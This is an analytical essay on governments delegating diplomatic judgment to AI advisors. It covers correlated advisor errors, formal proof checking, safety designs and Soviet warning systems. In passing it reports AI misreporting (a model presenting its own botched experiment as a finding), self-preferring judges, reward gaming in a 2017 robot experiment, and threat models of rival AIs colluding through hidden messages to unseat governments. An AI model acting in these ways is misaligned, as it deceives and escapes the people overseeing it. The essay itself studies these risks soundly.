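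A third similar advisor adds little. If three advisors made errors independently, they would be wrong about 0.14 percent of the time when they agreed. If each pair's errors correlate at 0.6, they would be wrong between 3.1 and 7.2 percent of the time when they agree, depending on how the errors overlap. For example, if all three are right or wrong together on 60 percent of questions and err independently on the rest, the rate is 6.8 percent, almost the same as for two advisors with the same correlation.

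Hossain and colleagues express this loss as an effective number of judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this effective number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. It measures how much independent information the judges' error rates contain, not how often a majority vote will be right.

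In the twelve-hour case, suppose that four of the advisor's 40 claims are false and a second advisor reviews all 40 in minutes. If the two advisors' errors were independent, the second would catch an average of 3.6 of the four false claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would catch an average of only 1.4, and the ministers would go ahead with two or three false claims that both systems had approved.

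### Models that prefer their own answers

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six recent models met that standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a ministry asked its AI advisor to choose between the advisor's own draft and an analyst's better memo, it could end up discarding the memo.

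*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of these tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a flaw in its own set-up. An advisor that made this mistake about a rival's system could report a weakness that did not exist.

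Other researchers dispute how much of this is favouritism. A model may approve its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, in which case it might approve anyone's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing judges with models of similar ability. The apparent self-preference fell by almost 99 percent on a set of mathematics problems, but on a broad multiple-choice test, seven of 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

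Where a judge really does favour its own answers, simple precautions do little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and favoured answers from its model family by about as much. Hiding which model wrote each answer did not help, and the bias was slightly larger than when the names were shown. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that having two commercial models reason for longer did not reduce their self-preference either.

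### Deals between rival systems

Two honest systems can make the same error without communicating. In collusion, systems that serve different owners choose to cooperate against those owners. Routine exercises can reveal shared errors but might reveal nothing about collusion, because a system that meant to betray its owner could give excellent advice until betrayal was worthwhile.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects one hope for a multipolar world, that people could reward AI systems for exposing one another. The paper first presents the reasoning for this hope. Systems that do not share human goals probably do not share each other's, so a system has no obvious reason to protect another that it supervises. People also choose where and how to run the systems, so they can arrange situations in which a system benefits from informing on another.

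The essay replies that powerful parties often exploit a weaker one together, even if they hate each other, because they can bargain with each other more quickly and precisely than with the weaker party. In its main example, two rival industrial nations arrive in a tribe's territory, and the tribe secretly offers to help one of them trap the other. That nation is tempted, but it meets its rival several times before it next meets the tribe, and it hints at the offer to gain small advantages. The rival works out what is happening and makes a better counter-offer, and the two nations settle at the tribe's expense.

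The government in the twelve-hour case is in a similar position to the tribe. Its offer may be attractive, but if the rivals' AI systems keep negotiating while ministers deliberate, one rival could use the offer to extract concessions from the other. This could happen even if each system served only its own side, but the danger is greater if the systems pursue goals of their own. The essay suggests they might then inspect each other's code, hide messages in ordinary text, or cooperate without messages because each can predict how the other reasons.

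A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence applies this to armed forces. American and Chinese military AI systems are likely to learn in broadly similar ways. If both turned out badly misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments from power, even if their goals differed. The two sides' systems strike such a deal in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that shows how one might work but is not evidence that one is likely.

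Gradient Institute says that agents which frontier laboratories were training and testing separately have recently found each other and begun to work together without explicit instructions. These agents did not serve hostile governments, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether rivals would strike a bargain. But it suggests that developers cannot keep systems apart just by giving them separate tasks.

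A reader commenting on the essay argues that systems with partly human-friendly goals would form a coalition around those goals, while the rest would form a weaker alliance of convenience, like the Axis powers in the Second World War. This could protect people if enough systems were at least partly aligned. Conspiring systems would also need to trust each other. In Davidson's scenario, countries cannot inspect a rival's AI closely enough to rely on its promises, and the same obstacle could stop two systems from relying on each other.

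Rewards for informers also work less well when the systems are alike. Suppose ten systems could seize power only if none of them reported the plan, and each has a 90 percent chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the plan stays secret about 35 percent of the time. If they are so alike that all ten make the same choice, it stays secret 90 percent of the time.

People must also be able to check an accusation, or a system could earn the reward by inventing a plot. They can check a mathematical proof without trusting its source, but they usually can't check a claim about another system's intentions that way. A false accusation would be particularly dangerous if it persuaded a government to switch off its defences or strike first.

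### Finding advisors that fail differently

The table compares four possible second opinions for an advisor that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The error rates and correlations are invented.

| Second opinion | Its error rate | Correlation with the advisor's errors | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar AI advisor | 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% | 7% |
| Equally accurate AI with different errors | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% | 13% |
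| Weaker AI with very different errors | 30% | 0.1 | 4.4% | 31% |
| Human analysts | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% | 24% |

The human analysts are wrong twice as often as the similar AI advisor but miss only half as many of the main advisor's errors. They also disagree with the main advisor more often, and the main advisor would be right in about seven of every ten disputes. Ministers would make the advice worse if they always sided with the analysts, so they would need time and evidence to settle each dispute.

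Buying advisors from different companies is easier than keeping human analysts, but the benefit is uncertain. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on factual claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A model from a different family may make more errors of its own, even if its errors are less correlated with the first model's.

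Hossain and colleagues got mixed results when they added five weaker models to six leading ones. A vote of all 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time on the general test, below the 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety questions, the larger group did better, with 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example of a question that a varied group averaging 72 percent accuracy gets right and a mostly GPT group averaging 81 percent gets wrong. It also proves that if errors were independent, the most accurate models would be the best choice. A government therefore has to measure its advisors' errors on relevant questions before it can tell whether variety helps.

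Human analysts may also make the same errors as the AI. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to be biased on the same topics as the models, perhaps because models learn from human writing. He compared only five topics, so this is tentative. Analysts who read the AI's answer first are likely to repeat some of its errors. They would contribute more if they worked from sources the AI did not have.

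A government can estimate shared error by planting false claims in realistic intelligence files and counting how many both advisors accept. Suppose each advisor accepts 10 percent of 100 planted claims. Both would accept the same four or more claims in about 2 percent of such tests if their mistakes were independent, but in 89 percent if the correlation between their mistakes were 0.6. But testers can plant only false claims they have thought of. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted, and it worked much less well on unfamiliar types of claim.

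The researchers also describe a check that needs no answer key. Staff ask each advisor separately about two claims that cannot both be true, such as "the split will last beyond March" and "the split will end by March". If both advisors accept both claims, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, this check revealed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It misses any mistake that both advisors make consistently, and a well-trained advisor would seldom contradict itself.

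These tests are harder to apply to a rival's system, which the government may never see. The rival might be running a model from the same family as the government's advisor, since some developers publish their models for anyone to download. It could then refine a deception until it fooled its own copy. If each system misses 10 percent of deceptions and their errors correlate at 0.6, a deception that fools the rival's copy has a 64 percent chance of fooling the government's advisor. A government can make this kind of refinement harder by keeping its choice of models secret and having analysts examine evidence that the rival does not know they have.

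## Machine-checked proofs and other narrow aids that people can verify

Two AI advisors can make the same mistake, so people might do better to rely on verification-only aids. These are tools whose output people use only after a person, or a simple program they trust, has checked it. It doesn't matter whether the AI is honest or whether a rival has tampered with it, because a wrong answer should fail the check. Mathematicians can already work this way, and if governments could too, they could use fast AI without handing over their judgment.

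### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, rather than as an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to finish.

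Volunteers certified the proof the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this because checking a formal proof takes no mathematical insight. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that such a proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if a rule permits it, whether the step came from a brilliant mathematician or a dishonest machine. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on a large computer, and another in just over three minutes.

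The kernel might contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to, but he built a checker and formally proved that it never accepts a false proof. The volunteers used it alongside several other checkers, and ran them all on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not reach.

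In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland and Rubinstein (2026) both ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose AI had found the proof. They used it to run the checkers rather than asking for its opinion, which might have shared the first system's errors. Both published what others needed to repeat the work, and dozens of people compiled the proof themselves.

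### What people still had to judge

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they think it means. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post includes a short formal version that looks right but is false, and so can't be proved, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may be easy to prove and the kernel would accept the proof.

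The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line. It is the claim that every zero of a certain function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. Experts had already vetted this line for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. People therefore had to judge only that line and the definitions behind it, and could leave the other 17 million lines to the programs.

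Other theorem statements are much longer. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups.

A checked proof may also leave people without an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Rubinstein's guide to the argument runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. This doesn't make the theorem any less certain, and a theorem stays true. But a similar gap would matter to a government, because advice to approach one of two rivals may stop being good when a fleet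 moves. Ministers who know only that the advice was right yesterday cannot tell whether it is right today. Understanding may come later, as it often does in mathematics. Five days after the original release, a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared, which the same reader could finish in about five weeks.

### What a government could check in twelve hours

*Intelligent AI Delegation* treats verifiability as one of the properties that should determine how people delegate a task. Mathematical proofs allow "trustless" delegation, while open-ended research requires either an agent people trust or expensive oversight. Advice to exploit a quarrel between two powers combines both kinds of task. The twelve-hour case allowed ninety minutes to check any factual claim, but the time needed to check real claims varies much more, as these invented examples show.

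| Claim | How to check it | Time needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister called the alliance "finished" | Listen to the recording | Minutes | Whether the minister meant it |
| The weaker power can pay for 70 days of imports | Redo the calculation | Minutes | Whether its published figures are accurate |
| Two brigades have left a shared base | Compare new and old satellite images | Minutes if a new image exists, otherwise hours | Why they left |
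| The split will last until spring | Wait, or study the advisor's record on similar forecasts | Days for the record, months for the outcome | Whether the record applies to such a rare event |
| The weaker power intends to keep the offer secret | No reliable check before the deadline | Not available in time | Almost everything |

An AI advisor can speed up the first three kinds of check by attaching the recording, the working or the image coordinates to each claim. Analysts would still need to get the recording or image from a source the advisor does not control.

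Checking facts removes only some of the doubt about a plan. Suppose each of the 40 factual claims has a 99 percent chance of being true, and the offer also depends on two judgments about the future, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. If these chances are independent, the chance that everything is right is about 43 percent. Checking all 40 facts and correcting the plan where necessary raises that to 64 percent, and the remaining doubt comes from the two judgments.

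Ministers can sometimes replace a judgment with a condition they can check. If they promise to pay the weaker power only after it withdraws two brigades, which a satellite can confirm, they don't need to know whether it is sincere. They still have to decide what observable event would count as a real break, much as someone using a proof checker has to choose the formal statement to prove. But the weaker power may refuse the condition, or the withdrawal may reveal the secret.

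Reading the advisor's reasoning is a poor substitute for such checks, and it is getting worse because leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When ministers cannot check a claim in time, they need another reason to trust the system that makes it. Researchers have proposed several designs that might provide one.

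### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the predicted harm is too great.

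In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to keep the system from developing goals by training it on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for what happens after people use its predictions. They would also separate claims from facts. If a foreign minister announces that an alliance is over, the data would record only that the minister said so, and the system would separately estimate whether the alliance was over. This would suit intelligence work, where much of the evidence consists of statements by people with something to gain.

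The guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. Let *p* be the predicted probability of a specific harm if the government acts, and *q* the probability if it does not. The guardrail blocks the action when

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) > α

where α is a limit that people set beforehand. Suppose the secret offer would raise the chance of war from 1 to 3 percent. The left side is then about 1.12. If ministers had set α at 0.69, which lets the odds of war no more than double, the guardrail would block the offer. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar check on an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

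An honest prediction can still be wrong, and ministers could not check the 3 percent figure in an hour. Bengio and his co-authors exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from their safety argument. They also require training data that nobody has selected to mislead the system, which is hard to ensure when rival states plant false evidence. The design would not stop an impatient owner from building the predictor into an agent, either. Scientist AI might therefore remove the advisor's incentive to deceive ministers but leave them just as dependent on it.

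### Guaranteed safe AI

A proposal closer to the Lean proof is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions could affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes;
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

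For a ship's air defences, the world model would cover the radar, the missiles and nearby aircraft. The specification might forbid firing at anything on a civilian flight path. The verifier would have to prove that the software never does this in any situation the model allows, or put an upper limit on the probability that it does.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) noted this difficulty. Engineers had mathematically verified seL4, the core of an operating system, but they knew exactly what kind of machine it would run on, while the designers of an AI system know its surroundings only partly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a model that covers every relevant effect and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. In diplomacy, such caution could make the verifier useless. A cautious model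 of a nuclear-armed rival would have to allow for war after almost any move, including doing nothing, so no option would pass. If the model's builders ruled out war, the secret offer would pass, but only because of that assumption.

The specification may also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of plain language into formal rules usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. Ministers could receive a valid proof that their advisor obeys a rule they never meant to set. The work required is no longer the main obstacle to formal proof, at least in mathematics. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work, while an AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But "an offer that does not provoke the other side"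 has no definition comparable to the one number theorists agree on for a prime.

### Delegates with no goals beyond the task

Another approach, supervised delegation, still uses AI systems that can act but limits what they try to achieve. A delegate tries to do only what its user intends within an assigned task, and has no lasting goals outside it. Developers train it to stay within the task by penalising anything extra it does, even if the user would have liked the result. Users continue to evaluate its behaviour after release, and developers use these evaluations to train later versions.

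Human oversight of AI depends on people recognising bad behaviour. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. A foreign ministry would have far more trouble judging whether an AI advisor had understood a rival or had only produced an analysis that looked convincing.

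This narrowness also has a drawback. If ministers ask a delegate to word the secret offer, it should do that and not argue for neutrality. But the board in Critch's story needed its executive to give unwelcome warnings. Ministers could make criticism of the plan a separate task, if they think of it and leave time to read the answer.

### How much misalignment people can accept

None of these designs promises perfect alignment, so it matters how much misalignment a user can tolerate. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, compare a principal, the person who may delegate, with an agent that may know more but want something different. The principal weighs three things:

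- accuracy: how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth;
- alignment: how closely its values match hers;
- reach: which situations and options it can get access to.

She is uncertain about all of them and delegates if she expects a better result than she would get alone.

Trusting an agent with any decision whatever is very demanding. If the two share the same values, the principal needs what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect it to be at least *t* too. If their values may differ, imagine that she learns exactly what the agent believes and wants. Under some technical assumptions, she should delegate every decision only if, for every pair of options *a* and *b*,

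she would then prefer *a* to *b* ⇒ the agent also prefers *a* to *b*

A single exception breaks the condition, because the next decision might be a choice between those two options.

Delegating within one context is much easier to justify. In an example by Herrmann and colleagues, from the 2026 conference version, Alice can open a box or leave it shut. A box's possible payoffs are equally likely, and a closed box pays nothing. Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can reach two more boxes.

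| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| A2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| A3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| A4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| A5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

If every box within reach is equally likely to come up, Alice earns 0.67 on average by opening A1 and A2 but not A3. Bob earns 1.9 by following the same rule. He could charge her a fee of 1 each time, and she would still get 0.9, more than she earns on her own.

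A small change to the example shows how the two results differ. Suppose Bob charges nothing but likes opening boxes so much that he opens all five. Alice still averages about 1.57 if she delegates, more than twice what she earns alone. But she should not delegate every problem to him. If A3 were the only box, he would open it and lose 1.67 on average, while she would leave it shut and lose nothing. And if A5 held a certain loss of 20 instead of a gain of 5, she would lose about 3.4 on average by delegating all five boxes.

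By this reasoning, a government could let a slightly misaligned advisor draft routine messages without trusting it with foreign policy as a whole. The calculation is much harder to apply to the secret offer because nobody knows the payoffs. An advisor that can bargain with a rival's AI in seconds has a long reach, which could bring ministers opportunities or dangers they would never otherwise have encountered. Herrmann and colleagues also leave sequences of decisions to later research, so their model does not account for the skills officials lose when they delegate repeatedly.

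### Whether governments would keep to narrow aids

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, narrow aids will improve quickly and broad advice will be least reliable where nobody can check it, which is a good reason to prefer narrow aids. But opportunities in a rivalry usually depend on open-ended judgments, so a government that accepts only verified work will have to pass up many that a bolder rival may take.

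Suppose ten openings arise in a year. A narrow aid lets the government use the three that depend mainly on checkable facts, and nine in ten such attempts succeed. A broad advisor lets it use all ten, but only six in ten succeed. Each success is worth 1 and each failure costs *L*. The broad advisor does better when

10 × (0.6 − 0.4L) > 3 × (0.9 − 0.1L)

or when *L* is less than about 0.9. If a rival takes every opening the government misses, and each one costs the government 0.5, the limit rises to about 1.8. Competition therefore makes the broad advisor more attractive, but a failure that costs twice as much as a success gains is still enough to favour the narrow aid. Failures that could lead to war cost far more than that. The danger is that ministers will misjudge *L*, because they see a missed opening at once, while a run of luck can hide the cost of failure for years.

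Mathematics offers some evidence of how developers behave under pressure. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 theorems. According to a Xena post, the code for about 38 of those theorems did not state the paper's main result. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, and the post's author has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formal versions. A sign error has since led mathematicians to retract three papers that had no Lean code.

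OpenAI published early, even though checking is unusually easy in that field and waiting a few more weeks would have done little harm. A government with a twelve-hour deadline would be under much more pressure to skip a check. Ministers who want to rely only on verified claims would have to decide in advance which claims need checking and who can stop the offer if a check is unfinished.

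## Warning systems meant to give leaders more time, from Soviet VRYAN to AI forecasting

Ministers would have less reason to skip a check if they had more time to decide. One response to the delegation trap is therefore for governments to use AI to gain time, and leave the decisions to people. AI could help a government notice a development sooner, or prepare the analysis before anyone needs it. Rivals can also gain time by keeping communication channels open, so that neither has to act at once.

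In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began using a computer model to warn its leaders if the United States might be tempted to attack. The model may have made them feel they had less time.

### How VRYAN scored the balance of power

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, developed the model and called it VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) that the US government released in 2015. It draws on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews.

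The KGB had told the Politburo, the ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without such a model. The program used "over 40,000 weighted elements", according to the report quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and state planners supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce and resources. The program set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union relative to that.

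| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

Some KGB officers had expected the score to rise as Soviet technology improved, but it fell. The report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of the score dropping below 40. But PFIAB found no apparent link between the model and military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared any action based on the model's scores.

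The model was right to treat Soviet forces as vulnerable. American simulations that imitated it suggested that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war aims required. But the KGB simply assumed that a much stronger United States might attack. The model's inputs were the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War, and they measured strength rather than intentions. A stagnant Soviet economy could therefore push the score towards the danger line even if nothing had changed in Washington.

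PFIAB suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the model partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A single number that seemed scientific may have appealed to them more than an analyst's opinion.

### From a score to a worldwide alert

According to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, the KGB's foreign intelligence branch used a computer program to prepare an estimate in early 1981. That May, KGB chief Yuri Andropov told a conference of KGB officers that the United States was actively preparing for war, and he made detecting a nuclear attack their first priority. Historians usually call the resulting intelligence operation RYaN.

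In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe VRYAN using files from the Stasi, East Germany's security service. The KGB created 300 posts for the work, and its catalogue of warning signs had grown to 292 by 1986. Officers had to watch blood banks, church leaders and the White House parking lot. A list from the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also includes movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

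From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. Gordievsky called this "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment".

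A long list of warning signs also produces alarms by chance. The Stasi judged that agents could watch 226 of the 292 signs. If each of those 226 independently had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any month, there would be at least one false alarm in about 90 percent of months.

The Soviet Navy cut the time allowed for submarines on duty to prepare a launch from four hours before 1980 to 20 minutes by the mid-1980s. Forces that can respond quickly may let leaders wait for better evidence, but shortening the response time can look to an opponent like preparation for an attack.

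Nobody knows how much of this urgency came from the model. PFIAB could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking, and Soviet leaders collected the data partly because they were already afraid. A warning tool built on the assumption that its users' fear is justified cannot test that assumption, but they may mistake its output for independent evidence that it is true.

### How dangerous 1983 was

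In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its officers practised releasing nuclear weapons. According to PFIAB, the Soviet Union responded with military and intelligence measures previously seen only in real crises, including putting its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Gordievsky remembered telegrams from Moscow that reported a non-existent alert at American bases and suggested that a countdown to war might have begun.

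Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and recommended not raising American readiness in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called his recommendation "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him what the Soviet moves might mean.

Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Some rank the episode second only to the Cuban Missile Crisis, while others consider it much less serious. PFIAB concluded that the Soviet fear was real and that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger". Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 had rejected this view and treated Soviet warnings of war as propaganda. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, thinks the warnings were sincere but also served as propaganda.

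Schaefer and his co-authors lacked the best evidence, a RYaN report from November 1983, and the Stasi began systematic collection only in 1985. The files they did have show that officials worried about false warnings. In August 1984, the KGB's Lev Shapkin spoke to the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis. These doubts may have made the system less dangerous than its design suggests.

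The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) was more critical of the American analysts than of the Soviet ones. It wanted estimates on grave questions to set out each plausible explanation, with a rough probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts in 1984 had seen only a 20 percent chance that the Soviet fear was real, and that ignoring a real fear would do 100 units of harm while needless restraint would do 5. The expected harm is then 20 from ignoring the fear and 4 from restraint, so restraint is the better choice even though the fear is probably a pretence. An AI warning tool that reported only the most likely explanation would omit the 20 percent chance that justifies restraint.

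### What AI forecasters can see, and how far ahead

Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* outlines three modern designs. With "ambient superforecasting", anyone could ask about the future as easily as they search the web and get a probability as good as an expert's. With "scenario planning on tap", people could explore where each course of action might lead. Automated open-source intelligence would use public information to give everyone professional analysis of political events.

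Forecasts of specific events have a large advantage over VRYAN because people can check their accuracy. Nobody could show that the Soviet Union's true score was 55 rather than 45. But if a system gives an alliance a 10 percent chance of breaking up this month, its owner can compare many such forecasts with what happened.

The main public test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and questions about data such as share prices. It compares AI systems with human superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had statistically matched the superforecasters by July 2026. Epoch AI explains that an uninformed guess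 scores 50 on the test and perfect forecasts score 100. On this scale, Lightning Rod's post *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives the superforecasters 69.3 and the company's own forecasting model 67.7.

*Not So Fast*, from the superforecasters' own firm, Good Judgment, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the test compares improving AI systems with human forecasts that haven't been updated. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that, as of spring, superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.039 on market questions, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. That is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 80 percent and 76 percent. By July, Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters on these questions. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned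 a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

These results cover short-range forecasts. A system gets a preliminary ranking after about ten days and joins the main leaderboard after 50. Such forecasts would be useful to a government hoping for a few days' or weeks' notice, but the results are little evidence of how well a system can predict next year's alliances.

A forecaster can also be accurate without giving early warning. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which already reflects what many people know. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of 527 forecasters, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, reliably beat that price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI models over 25 rounds, though it reports that superforecasters added much more in the one human round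 it could examine. A foreign ministry most needs warning of events that outsiders have not yet noticed, such as a secret quarrel between two partners. An AI could match the experts on public questions and still detect such a quarrel no sooner than anyone else.

### Doing the work beforehand

A government can prepare for a split without predicting when it will happen. Suppose that 30 of the 40 claims in the twelve-hour case concern things that change slowly, such as treaties, debts and fuel reserves. If analysts keep those 30 up to date, only ten need checking when the split comes. Six teams can check ten claims in three hours, so even the three-hour version would allow a full check but leave no time for discussion.

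AI could help maintain such files for dozens of possible crises. But a reader with experience in scenario planning objected to Forethought's design because the main benefit often comes from getting the relevant people to think together in a room. If a machine does the exercise, decision-makers may lose the skill, and they may consider fewer options because people with local knowledge no longer take part. The loss would be smaller if officials wrote the scenarios and used AI to find gaps in them.

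Prepared analysis can also be out of date, like the false record of the school in Minab. Each file therefore needs a date and a list of events that would make it obsolete. PFIAB endorsed a similar rule that intelligence estimates should always list future developments that could change their conclusions.

### Advisors that rivals could share

Two governments that distrust each other might both wait longer if they agreed on the facts. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines AI advisors that people turn to for advice, that have reliable methods for finding out what is true, and whose methods are similar enough for each side to trust the other's reasoning. Leaders would then understand the likely results of their moves and know that their rivals had heard similar advice. Goldhaber hopes this would let them avoid a runaway acceleration of AI if the advisors concluded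 that it was dangerous. He stresses that developers must not build in that conclusion, because people would stop trusting the advisors.

A mistake from 1983 shows what such an advisor might contribute. NATO was deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Warsaw Pact sources put their range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit Moscow with almost no warning. According to PFIAB, the real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. An advisor that both sides trusted could have corrected the error, but the United States would have had to give it secret test data, and the Soviet Union would have had to believe the data were complete.

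Goldhaber suggests that good reasoning might be enough to bring advisors into agreement, citing a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot disagree if their conclusions are common knowledge between them. Rivals rarely meet these conditions, because they hide their conclusions from each other and sometimes lie about them.

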